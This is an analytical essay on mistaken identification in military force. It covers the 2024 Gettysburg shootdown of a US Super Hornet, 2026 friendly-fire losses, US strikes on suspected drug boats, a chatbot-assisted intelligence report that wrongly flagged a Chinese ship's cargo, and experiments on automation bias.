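The cruiser reached the Red Sea on 18 December. Three days later the group launched its first strikes on Yemen. The *Gettysburg* took no part in planning them, and members of its watch team did not understand when the aircraft would leave or how they would return. The carrier's air wing had also briefed an air-defence plan that the air-defence commander had not fully approved and that did not reach every unit.

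### The night of the shootdown

Times are in GMT, three hours behind local time. The strikes began at about 17:00. From about 18:00 until just after 21:00, the cruiser had no Link 16, the data network ships and aircraft use to share their positions and identities. The Houthis retaliated sooner than the Navy expected. The strike group shot down two cruise missiles and two attack drones, a US official told TWZ. Commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend against the attack. This decision surprised the cruiser's captain, Justin Hodges, so much that he called his superiors to voice concern.

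When the jets finally came back, some radio messages went unacknowledged, and observers on the cruiser believed every friendly aircraft had already landed. If that had been true, anything still flying towards the carrier would have been suspect.

The crew's equipment gave them little reason to doubt this belief. They had reduced the main radar's coverage because their helicopter was landing, and restored it only shortly before the shots. The radar on the group's early-warning aircraft had a fault, and the ship's IFF system was malfunctioning. A new team had just taken over in the combat information centre, and nobody had told them about the IFF fault, according to The Washington Times (2025). The Super Hornets appeared on their screens as "unknown".

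The cruiser fired two SM-2 surface-to-air missiles between 23:25 and 23:26. The first jet, which had been refuelling other aircraft, was on its approach to the carrier. Its crew saw the launch and assumed that the missile was aimed at a drone they had been looking for. Then the missile turned towards them. According to a source quoted by The Maritime Executive, they ejected about three seconds before it hit. The crew of the second jet saw the explosion, then a missile heading for them, and the pilot lit the afterburners. The missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the jet. The cruiser's crew also targeted a third friendly jet but did not fire at it.

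At 23:25 the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly markings on a track that the group had labelled a cruise missile. Then somebody radioed, "Stop shooting at us." Seck writes that the battle watch captain, a duty officer with the authority to stop the cruiser, did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. TWZ reports that the cruiser's crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. The delay left the third jet in danger, but it probably did not cause the second launch, which came within about a minute of the first.

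### Silence on several channels

In Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, Kevin Eyer, a retired officer who commanded three Aegis cruisers, described how the safeguards failed. He wrote in early 2025, before the Navy's report came out, and relied on unnamed sources. The report confirms his general account of faulty IFF and data links, but only his article supports several of the details below.

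According to Eyer, ships under attack that night had orders to shoot anything "not positively identified as friendly". This was a human judgement, but commanders had made it before anyone had seen the contacts. The order resembles the "unknown assumed enemy" label that the *Vincennes* crew had to use in 1988.

The main protection for a friendly aircraft was Mode 5, an encrypted form of IFF. The cruiser's weapon system automatically sends a Mode 5 query before it launches a missile and will not fire if it gets a valid reply. But it can still fire if it gets no reply, so a fault that loses the reply leaves the aircraft unprotected. Engineers could require proof that IFF is working before each launch, but then a ship with a broken IFF system could not defend itself against a real missile.

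Eyer says that some of three kinds of information got stuck in the cruiser's command software: Mode 5 replies, Link 16 position reports, and reports from operators who identify aircraft by their radar emissions. If all three were missing, the crew would have seen what looked like three separate signs of an enemy, even though a single software fault could have caused them all. Eyer also repeats a report that the jet was not transmitting on Link 16, which would explain the missing position reports without a software fault. A separate network that pools radar data from several ships could have identified the jet, but it was down.

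Several people had information identifying the jet as friendly. One operator on the cruiser had received a valid Mode 5 reply from it before the helicopter landing interrupted radar coverage. When the radar picked the jet up again, the crew labelled it a hostile missile, and the operator did not stop them. Another operator recognised the jet's radar emissions and pressed a button to report this, but his report did not get through either. A woman on the carrier said over the air-defence circuit that the jet was friendly, but she did not repeat it forcefully enough for anyone to act.

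### What fits into 84 seconds

A real cruise missile leaves very little time for any of this. It flies low, so the curve of the Earth hides it from a ship's radar until it is close. Allowing for the way air bends radar waves, the greatest distance at which the radar can see it is roughly

$$d \approx 4.12\left(\sqrt{h_r}+\sqrt{h_m}\right)$$

where d is in kilometres and the heights of the radar and the missile, h_r and h_m, are in metres. A radar 15 metres above the water can first see a missile flying at 5 metres when it is about 25 kilometres away. At 300 metres per second, just under the speed of sound, the missile arrives about 84 seconds later.

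The crew cannot use all of that time. Suppose they want to destroy the missile at least 5 kilometres from the ship, with an interceptor that averages 900 metres per second. The missile reaches that distance after 67 seconds and the interceptor needs almost 6 seconds to get there, so the crew must launch within about 62 seconds. If they also want five seconds to see whether the interceptor hit, and time for a second shot, they must launch the first within about 48 seconds.

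The times in the next table are invented, but a crew has to take these steps in some form. The last column lists what happened on the *Gettysburg*.

| Step | Mostly by hand | With more automation | On the *Gettysburg* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Build a track from several radar echoes | 8 s | 6 s | The helicopter landing had reduced radar coverage |
| Check IFF and the data link | 6 s | 1 s | Both systems were faulty |
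| Compare the track with the flight plan | 10 s | 1 s | The crew did not understand the plan for the jets' return |
| Inform the captain and hear objections | 15 s | 10 s | People who knew better did not get through |
| Decide | 8 s | 8 s | The captain had lost track of the situation |
| Assign and launch an interceptor | 5 s | 2 s | The crew launched two missiles |
| **Total** | **52 s** | **28 s** | |

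Working mostly by hand, the crew has time for one shot but not two. Automation saves 24 seconds, which leaves 20 to spare even after allowing for a second shot. That is enough time for someone to radio the carrier and ask whether it has a jet at that position.

Automation saves the most time where software compares two sets of data, but its results can only be as accurate as the data. The Navy changed its plan for the jets that evening. A computer still using the old plan would have wrongly indicated, within one second, that no friendly aircraft should be there. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* reports that investigators found people up and down the chain of command relied too much on the ship's technology. Faster checks with the same faults would probably have made this overreliance worse.

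### More time, better data or better teamwork

The 84-second limit did not apply to the Super Hornets. An aircraft flying at 1,000 metres comes into the same radar's view about 146 kilometres away, and these jets had taken off from the group's own carrier. The crew were short of time because they had labelled the jets as cruise missiles. If they had kept the label "unknown", they could have waited and watched the jets line up to land.

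The investigators concluded that people across the strike group had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident" (quoted in Task & Purpose, *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*). That is easier to judge afterwards than it was in a dark room at half past two in the morning. Fortune (2024) notes that Houthi attacks had at times left sailors only seconds to decide. But more time would have helped only if somebody had used it to question the aircraft's classification.

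Better data would very likely have prevented both shots. If Eyer is right about the weapon system, a single valid Mode 5 reply at the moment of launch would have blocked the missile. But IFF equipment will sometimes fail, and a simpler improvement that night would have been to tell the new watch team that their equipment was not working.

Bayes' rule gives an idea of how much that would have mattered. Suppose that ten friendly jets and two cruise missiles approach the group in an hour, so the odds of a missile are 2 to 10 before any check. A missile never sends a valid reply. If the IFF system misses only 2% of friendly jets, silence is 50 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly jet, and a silent contact has a 91% chance of being a missile. If the system misses half of the friendly jets, silence is only twice as likely from a missile and the chance falls to 29%, but the crew would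 see the same blank space on the screen.

Even a 29% chance that the contact is a missile is enough to justify firing under the formula from the previous section, if a wrong shot would kill two airmen and a missile would kill 20 sailors. But at that probability, it can be better to check with the carrier first. Suppose that a radio call correctly identifies 95% of missiles and 90% of friendly jets. At 29%, firing at once leads to 1.4 expected deaths and calling first leads to 0.4, so calling is better unless the delay raises a missile's chance of getting through by more than 18 percentage points. At 91%, firing at once leads to only 0.2 expected deaths, while calling first leads to 0.9, because the carrier sometimes mistakes a missile for one of its jets. A crew that trusts its IFF has little reason to call, so the new watch team needed to know about the fault to see why they should.

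The Navy put most weight on teamwork. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's public summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), cites a lack of joint training, of cohesion across the group and of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, which means speaking up, and persisting, when a colleague seems to be making a mistake. Forceful backup would have helped here, but teaching it is risky if people only learn to be louder. On the *Vincennes*, the man who shouted most was the one who wrongly thought the airliner was descending. A report that someone can check, such as "that track gave a valid Mode 5 reply four minutes ago", deserves more attention than a confident assertion.

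Poor teamwork probably contributed more to the second shot than poor data did. By then the first jet's crew had ejected, and other people in the group could see or hear that something was wrong. The investigators thought the admiral commanding the strike group should have stopped the cruiser from firing again. But he had less than a minute to do so, and his staff, which took almost five minutes to give any order, was not organised to act that quickly.

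### Blame and repairs

The investigators found that the captain's decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent". They accepted that earlier decisions, some beyond his control, had limited his options, but said he could have understood and reduced the problems with his equipment and crew. They judged him more harshly than the Navy judged the captain of the *Vincennes*, whom it cleared of negligence after his ship killed 290 people.

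The public record does not show what consequences followed. The Navy blacked out the names and punishments in the report. Hodges left the ship in January 2025. The Washington Times describes this as the end of a standard two-year tour, and Eyer wrote that the Navy had not fired Hodges but that his career was over. Some of the aircrew's accounts had already appeared on social media, and investigators learned that the airmen were upset because they saw no accountability and no effort to prevent another shootdown.

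Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who approved the investigation, wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk building up in the strike group. Eyer also blames the Navy's engineering command for delivering seriously faulty software and not telling the ship about the faults.

Officers who briefed reporters in December 2025 said the IFF problem affected ships "across the board". Since the shootdown, the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in the Aegis system and has started 15 training initiatives, according to TWZ. It also set up an Office of Warfighting Advantage to bring lessons from accidents into training. The software repairs address a known cause and should protect aircraft on many ships. The training is harder to judge because the Navy has published no figures on how often crews now catch a false label that their equipment supports.

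### Friendly fire in the 2026 war with Iran

On 4 December 2026, an American F-16 pilot ejected near the coast of Oman, and US forces rescued him. Two days later, US Central Command gave a preliminary explanation of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'*). The command said Iranian forces had just launched several drone and missile attacks on shipping and American forces. It has not explained how the other aircraft's crew made the mistake, so it is too early to compare the causes with those on the *Gettysburg*.

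The United States at first treated the loss as a probable Iranian missile strike. Iran denied this and, citing its own air-defence data, said that another F-16 had fired, according to *US Says F-16 Fighter Downed Near Strait of Hormuz* (Lee, 2026). The American finding agrees with Iran's account on the main point. The mistake about the target had thus led to a two-day mistake about the attacker, and President Trump may have been under pressure to retaliate for something Iran had not done. The Pentagon also announced that it would replace the phrase "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting".

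The war's largest confirmed loss of this kind came on its third day, 2 March, when three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait just after seven in the morning local time. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM (2026) said that Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake during an Iranian attack with aircraft, missiles and drones, and Kuwait acknowledged the incident. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* summarises later reports, which officials have not confirmed, suggesting that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot fired all three missiles while responding to drones. If so, the pilot probably misidentified the group of aircraft once and had two chances to correct the mistake between shots.

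In all of these cases, friendly jets were flying in the same airspace as enemy drones and missiles. Drones make identification harder partly because navies and air forces send up more of their own aircraft to hunt them. In February 2024, a German warship in the Red Sea made a similar mistake and fired at an American Reaper drone. The drone survived only because a malfunction in the ship's radar kept the missiles from reaching it, Business Insider reports.

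Abraham (2026), in *Iran war*, counts at least four American fighter jets lost to apparent friendly fire in the conflict, and an Israeli soldier killed by his own side in southern Lebanon in April. Counts of friendly fire are probably more complete than counts of civilians hit by mistake. An air force notices when a jet is missing, and the crew can often describe what happened. People on a fishing boat may have no radio to tell a warship to stop shooting, and the force that fired on them may never learn who they were.

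## US strikes on suspected drug boats, 2025–2026: status decided by intelligence

Between September 2025 and early December 2026, the US military destroyed more than 70 boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific and killed about 250 people, whom it accused of smuggling drugs. The military struck the boats because intelligence linked them to groups that the US government had designated as terrorist. The boats were not attacking anyone, so commanders did not have to decide within seconds, as the guards who shot Indian fishermen in 2012 thought they had to. People decided which boats to strike, and nothing published about the campaign indicates that a weapon picked its own targets.

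The first strike, on 2 September 2025, killed all 11 people aboard a speedboat from Venezuela. By the end of November the military had blown up 22 vessels and killed 83 people, according to New York Times figures quoted in *Even as U.S. Blows Up Boats, Coast Guard Captures Others at Sea* (Chuck Hill's CG Blog, 2026). The Lead Inspector General's *Operation Southern Spear* (2026), a quarterly report to Congress named after the campaign, counts 12 vessels and 40 deaths from January to March 2026, and 19 vessels and 56 deaths from April to June.

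In late June, US Southern Command, which runs the campaign, paused the strikes to help with earthquake relief in Venezuela and to review its procedures. According to *US Kills Two More in Caribbean Boat Strike* in Drug War Chronicle, an advocacy group's newsletter, it resumed them in August under revised, secret targeting guidance. *U.S. Sunk Suspected Trafficking Boats* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) reports that four strikes between July and September killed 13 people. A strike on 30 November killed six, and another on 5 December killed two.

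After that last strike, CBS News' *U.S. military destroys alleged drug boat in Caribbean Sea, killing 2 people* (2026) put the total at 248 or more. Drug War Chronicle counts 251, including 23 people who survived a strike but were not recovered. Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026) calls the November strike the 73rd the government had disclosed, which would make the December one the 74th. Southern Command told the Lead Inspector General that it could not release a full account of its strikes, so outsiders must rely on its public statements.

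### Choosing a boat

The military may strike only groups on its list of designated terrorist organisations, and it does not publish the full list. According to the Lead Inspector General, General Francis Donovan, the head of Southern Command, told Congress in March 2026 that the military looks at what the people on a boat are doing and whether they belong to a listed group.

Officials had described a looser test the previous October. Representative Sara Jacobs, a Democrat who attended a classified briefing, told The Intercept (2025) that Pentagon officials "do not need to positively identify individuals on the vessels" and need only show a connection to a listed group "or affiliate". In The Week's *Pentagon unable to name boat strike casualties*, she said the connection could be "as much as three hops away".

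A hop is one link in a chain of contacts. If, in a hypothetical case, a gang member deals with 20 people, each of them deals with 20 more, and each of those with another 20, the third hop would reach up to 8,000 people. That could include everyone in a fishing port where a gang operates, so a three-hop link would be very weak evidence that someone belonged to the gang. Officials presumably combine such links with other evidence, such as a boat's route or what its crew loaded.

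The two accounts are hard to reconcile. The military may have tightened its standard between October and March, or Donovan may have used "member" broadly. The military seems to have applied the usual requirement of positive identification to the boat and then assumed that everyone aboard shared its status. After the November strike, Southern Command cited "confirmed intelligence" about the boat's part in trafficking and called the six dead "narco-terrorists", but it gave no names or nationalities, according to Inquisitr.

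### Enemy fighters or criminal suspects

The government's legal case starts from the claim that the cartels are armed enemies. When President Trump notified Congress of the first strike on 4 September 2025, he called the cartels terrorist organisations and cited their "paramilitary capabilities" to threaten the United States. OPB's *U.S. military says strikes on 3 boats in the eastern Pacific Ocean* (2025) reports that Trump has since said the country is in an "armed conflict" with the cartels and that the strikes are a necessary escalation to stem the flow of drugs. The government also argues that the strikes are national self-defence.

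If the cartels are at war with the United States and the crews are their fighters, the military may attack the crews because of their status and has no duty to try arresting them first.

Critics reject the first premise. Writing as the UN's Special Rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, Saul (2026) concludes in *Killing “narco-terrorists” at sea* that the attacks are serial extrajudicial killings, with no justification in self-defence, the law of war, the law of the sea or the treaties against drug trafficking. On this view, smuggling cocaine is a crime, not an armed attack, and smugglers are civilians. A state may arrest and try them but may kill them only to protect life from an imminent threat. Human Rights Watch's *United States* (2026) also calls the campaign unlawful. Pentagon officials told lawmakers they did not plan to ask Congress for authorisation, and Jacobs told The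 Intercept (2025) that a vote would not help, "because we are not in an armed conflict with these cartels".

An armed conflict between a state and a non-state group generally requires an organised group and sustained fighting. The Coast Guard's experience is good evidence that no such fighting was happening at sea. It stopped 212 suspected smuggling boats between September 2024 and early October 2025 without using lethal force, though it used non-lethal force 105 times to warn or disable boats. In five years it had shot and killed one smuggling suspect, during a boarding that involved ramming, according to a New York Times report quoted on Chuck Hill's CG Blog. Boarding parties would expect much more gunfire from an enemy force. Some of the groups are heavily armed on land, but their violence against rivals or other governments does not by itself put them at war with the United States.

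Even if an armed conflict existed, the government would have to show that the people on a boat were fighters. A courier whom a gang pays by the trip may have no fighting role. Designating a group as terrorist doesn't settle this, because the designation is a decision about the group under American law, while a person's legal status in war depends on the facts about the conflict and that person.

The self-defence argument depends on treating overdoses as the harm that the strikes prevent. Fortune (2025) reports that just under 20,000 people in the United States died from cocaine overdoses in a year. But boarding a boat keeps its cocaine off the market as effectively as a missile strike does, so the case for killing the crews rests on deterrence. From April to June 2026, the Coast Guard made 25 drug interdictions, seized nearly 21 tons of cocaine and detained 45 suspects.

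The evidence that the strikes deter trafficking is mixed. Coast Guard seizures fell by 36% in the six months to March 2026 compared with a year earlier, which is consistent with deterrence. However, experts cited by the Lead Inspector General say traffickers have moved cocaine to land routes and container ships. Seizures may also have fallen because the Coast Guard had fewer cutters in the area, only about two a day that spring, down from five in August and September 2025.

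### The dead and the survivors

The Associated Press visited a part of Venezuela from which some of the boats had sailed and identified four of the dead. Residents and relatives described the dead as mostly labourers or fishermen who earned $500 a trip, according to Fortune. If these accounts are right, the military was probably correct that the boats carried drugs, but the men look more like hired crew than members of a fighting force.

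The government's treatment of people it catches alive supports that reading. The Coast Guard sent home most of the suspects it captured on the same routes, after the Justice Department told prosecutors to concentrate on bigger cases. An agent quoted by Chuck Hill's CG Blog pointed out the contradiction in killing some smugglers as "so dangerous and so horrible" while deporting others because their offences are "so minor". In October 2025 the United States also sent home two men who had survived a strike, which would be unusual treatment for captured enemy fighters.

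Eleven people were on the boat hit in the first strike, about three times the average number killed per boat since then. Turse (2026), in *Top Pentagon Official Admits Boat Strike May Have Killed Victims*, reports an official's admission that the dead may have included victims of human trafficking. Officials also told reporters that the boat seemed to have turned back before the missile hit. The change of course would matter to a claim of self-defence, but not to an attack based on status.

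Two people survived the first missile that day, and the military killed them with a second strike. One lawmaker told PBS News Hour that all four strikes on the boat were "entirely lawful and needful". Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, saw two people "in clear distress" on a destroyed vessel. The law of war forbids attacks on shipwrecked enemies who have stopped fighting, so the second strike needs a separate justification even if the government is right about the armed conflict.

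Few survivors have been able to give their own account. By the end of June 2026, the Coast Guard had searched after ten strikes. One search found a survivor and two bodies, and the other nine found nobody. The Coast Guard did not search after the four strikes between July and September. It told Bureaucracy Times that it relies on Southern Command to report survivors and had received no such reports.

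The Pentagon's report on civilian casualties in 2025 counts no civilians among the people killed on the boats, according to Turse's *Total Whitewash* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *US Military Claims Legal Compliance Amid Unlawful Killings* (2026) reports that the Pentagon claimed "a strong record of compliance with the law of war". Officials had told Congress that they did not know the identities of everyone they had killed, so they cannot have checked each person and must have assumed that anyone on a targeted boat was an enemy.

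### The Ecuadorian fishing boats

Three incidents near the Galápagos Islands in early 2026 are not part of the acknowledged campaign. The fishing boat *Fiorella* disappeared on 20 January, and eight of its crew are still missing. The crews of two other boats say drones attacked them in March.

One of those crews is suing the US government, and The Maritime Executive's *Ecuadorian Fishermen Sue U.S. Government Over Drone Strike on Their Vessel* (2026) sets out the claim. *La Negra Francisca Duarte II* left the port of Manta on 2 March with 18 people aboard (Amnesty International gives 16). The Ecuadorian navy boarded the boat as it was returning home, searched it for three hours, found nothing wrong and let it go. Hours later, on 17 March, two armed drones bombed the boat about 385 nautical miles from Manta, setting it on fire and badly burning two men.

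The crew escaped in small boats and headed for a nearby blue ship, where armed personnel, some of whom seemed to be from the US Coast Guard, held them at gunpoint. The plaintiffs say their captors treated the two burned men but tied up and mistreated others. A Salvadoran vessel then took everyone to El Salvador, seven days away, and they later returned to Ecuador. There are no reports that anyone prosecuted them. To try to overcome the US government's usual immunity, their lawyers filed under a law that lets people sue it over events at sea much as they would sue a private shipowner.

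The crew of the *Don Maca* describe a similar attack on 26 March. They say a boat flying a US flag approached afterwards and a man asked how many were dead and how many injured. Their lawyer gives a different order of events in Common Dreams (2026), saying that a US vessel first forced the men aboard and someone blew up their boat once they were in custody. The order affects what the attackers knew, because in the lawyer's version they saw the crew up close before the boat was destroyed.

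Human Rights Watch's *US/Ecuador* (2026) is the fullest independent investigation. The organization interviewed 13 survivors and found their accounts largely consistent with vessel-tracking data, satellite images, photographs and medical records. It concluded that US authorities were probably involved in some way or at least knew about the attacks, but it did not establish who flew the drones. The fate of the *Fiorella*'s crew remains unknown.

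The Pentagon and the Coast Guard deny responsibility for all three incidents. Southern Command referred journalists to Ecuador, whose port authority hung up on them, according to Common Dreams. Neither government answered Human Rights Watch's questions. Rios and Schmitz (2026) noted in *Mysterious bomb-dropping drones sank their fishing boats, survivors say* that in August the Washington Post had linked the attacks to a covert CIA programme. In November the Post traced an aircraft that had flown near the incidents to contractors with CIA links. The Pentagon's denial could be accurate even if the CIA was responsible, because the CIA is a separate agency.

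If the plaintiffs' account is true, the navy's search was the best evidence anyone had about the *Duarte II*, and the drone operators either did not receive the result or ignored it. But a clean search does not fully establish what a boat is used for. Ecuador's government says that fishing vessels sunk in a later operation supplied smugglers with fuel at sea, and fuel stored on a fishing boat may not look suspicious.

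In that operation, in September 2026, US forces removed the crews before sinking the boats, so the men were alive to answer the accusation. The wife of one crew member told reporters that the men had been fishing and had only fish aboard, gCaptain reports. After 28 men from two of the boats reached Manta, a judge released them because prosecutors had not shown evidence of a crime. As Bureaucracy Times points out, the ruling did not decide whether the boats had been used to help traffickers, and sinking the boats may have destroyed evidence for either side.

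### Right by the criteria, wrong about status

Attacking a smuggling boat can be unlawful even if the intelligence about it is correct. Suppose that analysts are right 95% of the time when they decide that a boat carries drugs for a listed group. If the government is right about the law and everyone aboard is a fighter, 5% of the strikes are mistakes. If the critics are right, every strike is a mistake, even when the analysts identified the boat correctly. Better sensors could reduce the number of misidentified boats, but if the critics are right, every strike would still be a mistake. Software trained on the military's past decisions would have the same problem, and it could score very well in tests that used those decisions as the right answers.

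Nobody outside the government can check even the 95%, because the strikes usually destroy the cargo and kill the crew. The closest substitute for such a check is the Coast Guard's record of what it found on suspected smuggling boats. The Coast Guard figures cover September 2024 to early October 2025 and come from a letter that Malashenko (2025) quotes in *Fact Check*.

| Where the Coast Guard stopped the boats | Boats stopped | No contraband | No contraband and no apparent federal crime |
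| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All areas | 212 | 41 (19%) | 24 (11%) |
| Caribbean | 69 | 14 (20%) | 11 (16%) |
| Off Venezuela (included in the Caribbean row) | 14 | 3 (21%) | 2 (14%) |

If 11% of the 74 disclosed strikes also hit boats whose crews had committed no apparent crime, that would be about eight boats and, at the campaign's average, nearly 30 people. The real figure could be lower. Experts cited in *Is Rand Paul right that a quarter of Coast Guard searches* (Putterman, 2025) said the military may have had intelligence about the boats it struck that the Coast Guard lacked about the boats it searched. Some crews also throw their cargo overboard before a boarding, so finding no drugs doesn't prove a crew innocent. The figure could also be higher, because a Coast Guard crew sees a boat at close range before deciding to board it. The letter counts crimes, so it doesn't show how many smugglers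 belonged to a listed group.

The lack of officially confirmed mistakes is weak evidence that there were none. If eight of the 74 boats had innocent crews, and each mistake had a 5% chance of being officially confirmed, the chance that none would be confirmed is 0.95 to the eighth power, or 66%. A faultless campaign is only about 1.5 times as likely to produce a record with no confirmed mistakes as a campaign that killed eight innocent crews.

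The Pentagon's inspector general has begun two evaluations, one of how Southern Command handles surveillance intelligence and one of whether the military followed its six-step targeting process. Both may uncover careless work, but a targeting team can follow every step and still hit the wrong boat. Analysts could test the intelligence directly by applying the strike criteria to boats that the Coast Guard is about to board, recording their conclusions, and comparing them with what the boarding parties find. This would measure how often the intelligence is wrong about drugs, and questioning the crews would give some idea of how often it is wrong about membership. The Coast Guard still boards enough boats for such a test, 25 in three months.

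## The mistaken AI report of 2026 and experiments on trusting machine advice

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East. According to a US intelligence report, the ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had written the report with the help of a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. The chatbot was only a decision-support system, but the people who made every decision that followed nearly acted on its mistake.

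The public account of the episode comes from CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), which relied on four unnamed sources. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN's questions, according to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026).

### From a chatbot's answer to a boarding party

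The analyst, who worked for Special Operations Command, asked the chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined open-source information with classified signals intelligence and concluded that the cargo included nuclear weapons components. With more help from AI, the analyst wrote this up in the usual format for intelligence reports, and the document circulated within the military.

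Two of CNN's sources said armed personnel were preparing to board. One of them and a third source said military aircraft were already in the air. Officials examined the report more closely only just before the operation was due to start, according to CNN's text quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). They found that the analyst had used an AI chatbot, which was wrong about the cargo, and they called off the boarding. One source described the report as "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The remark about war is one person's guess about how China would have reacted, though a boarding would at least have caused a serious diplomatic dispute.

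Other outlets retold the story with small differences that affect who gets the blame. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes the misidentification to the analyst. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* reports that an analyst discovered the error, whereas CNN reported that the analyst missed it and officials found it.

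The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* calls the chatbot's conclusion a hallucination, meaning that the software made it up. That may be right, but CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. The manifest might have listed a pump or machine tool that could go to either a refinery or a weapons plant, or the intercepted messages might have been misleading. Anyone who read the manifest could have caught invented components, but catching a misjudgment about an ambiguous item would also have required knowledge of nuclear equipment.

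### The checks that failed

The analyst had the best chance to catch the error, with access to both the chatbot's answer and the intelligence behind it. The mistake was harder for later readers to see, because the finished report looked like any other and didn't show that the claim came from a chatbot.

Officers reasonably treat a standard format as a sign that a trained person has weighed the sources. The format was some evidence of this when formatting a report took an analyst hours. Software can now put any claim into the same format within seconds, so the format is very weak evidence that anyone has weighed the sources.

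The commanders who received the report treated it as accurate and started preparing. If they had all read the same document, their agreement added no new evidence. The reference to two kinds of intelligence may also have made the claim look better supported than it was, since the chatbot had combined them itself.

CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before and that the military has no joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes in choosing targets, according to The Maritime Executive. AI tools and safety standards vary across the government. Meanwhile, under its January 2026 AI strategy, the Pentagon aims to give three million civilian and military personnel access to leading models "at all classification levels", according to The Jerusalem Post.

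Using chatbots on that scale to look for very rare things raises the same base-rate problem as Patriot's alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that one cargo ship in 10,000 carries nuclear weapons components, and that a chatbot recognises every such cargo but wrongly reports one on 0.5% of other ships. Among 10,000 ships, it would flag one correctly and about 50 wrongly. The analyst presumably had some reason to ask about this ship. But even if it was ten times as likely as an average ship to carry such a cargo, a chatbot's report that it did would be right only about one time in six.

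### Why there was time to catch it

Officials caught the error with a simple check, comparing the report's conclusion with the intelligence behind it. CNN's account doesn't explain what prompted them. The prospect of boarding a Chinese ship probably made somebody want to be sure, in which case the same error about a less sensitive ship might not have been caught.

They had time because a cargo ship is slow and its cargo was not about to hurt anyone, whereas the crew of the *Gettysburg* would have had 84 seconds to act against a real cruise missile. At 14 knots, a ship covers about 340 nautical miles in a day, and a boarding party needs hours to get into position. In the earlier formula for probing, another hour's delay barely reduced the chance of stopping the ship. That time was also available before any aircraft took off, but nobody used it to check the report.

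The plan to board the ship also allowed for one more check. If the operation had gone ahead, a search should have shown that the nuclear components were not there. By then the operation would have damaged relations with China, but the crew would probably have been alive. A missile strike like those on the suspected drug boats would have killed people and sunk the evidence.

### A robot that disagreed at random

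The analyst's acceptance of the chatbot's answer looks like automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it against other evidence. One case cannot show how common this bias is. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) measured it in two experiments with simulated drone strikes, reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*.

In the first, 135 people each went through 12 rounds. In each round they saw eight greyscale images of possible targets for 650 milliseconds each, four marked with an enemy symbol and four with a symbol for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant said which symbol it had carried and how confident they were. A humanlike robot then gave its opinion, and the participant answered again and chose whether to fire a missile. The instructions included a reminder that mistakes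 could kill children.

The robot agreed at random in half the rounds and disagreed in the other half, without the participants knowing. Their first answers were right 72.1% of the time. When the robot disagreed, they changed their answer in 58.3% of cases, and their accuracy in those rounds fell to 53.8%, little better than chance. They also reversed their decision about whether to kill in 61.9% of cases. When the robot agreed, they kept their answer 98.8% of the time and became more confident, even though its random agreement was no evidence that they were right.

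People who switched to the robot's answer were mostly unsure to begin with, and switching did not make them more confident. Their average confidence was about 49% before the robot disagreed with them and 48% after they switched. Those who kept their own answer had started at about 66%.

If people's first answers were as accurate in the rounds where the robot disagreed as in the rest, the published percentages imply that they abandoned about 53% of their correct answers and 72% of their wrong ones. They had some sense of when they were wrong, but not enough to make up for the correct answers they lost.

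Changing an answer could be reasonable. Someone who is right 72% of the time should defer to an adviser who is right 90% of the time, and the participants could not know that the robot was guessing. It told them that it was programmed to process imagery but could make mistakes, and they did not learn during the task whether they or the robot had been right. The experiment therefore shows how much people trust a machine with no track record, and they might trust it less after seeing it make mistakes.

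The same figures give a rough idea of what happens with a better machine. Suppose the machine is right with probability q, its mistakes are unrelated to the person's, and people defer to it exactly as often as they did to the random robot. When the machine is right, the person ends up right about 91.2% of the time. When it is wrong, they end up right only 34.1% of the time. Their overall accuracy is

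$$0.912\,q + 0.341\,(1-q)$$

| Machine's accuracy | Person alone | Person with the machine's advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 72% | 63% |
| 70% | 72% | 74% |
| 80% | 72% | 80% |
| 90% | 72% | 85% |
| 99% | 72% | 91% |

The person and machine together do better than either alone only if the machine's accuracy is between about 67% and 79%. Below that range, the machine's advice makes the person less accurate than they would be alone. Above it, the person overrides correct advice more often than they correct wrong advice, so the machine would do better alone. In practice people would probably defer more to a machine they knew was 99% accurate, so the bottom row is likely too pessimistic.

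The robot was equally persuasive whether it stood in the room or appeared on a screen. In the second experiment, Holbrook and colleagues varied how humanlike a virtual robot was. People trusted the most humanlike version modestly more than the least humanlike one, but they reversed most of their decisions when any version disagreed with them.

The task tested memory for a briefly shown symbol, and the researchers did not intend it to imitate how a military identifies targets. Participants could not zoom in, wait or ask for another sensor, as an operator often can, so they had little evidence to check the robot's opinion against.

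### Knowledge, cadets and chatbots

In 2024 Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, a paper on an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, and could change their answers after receiving advice from a human analyst or an AI. The main result was that people with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice, while those who knew a little about it were the most prone to automation bias. The effect levelled off among those who knew the most.

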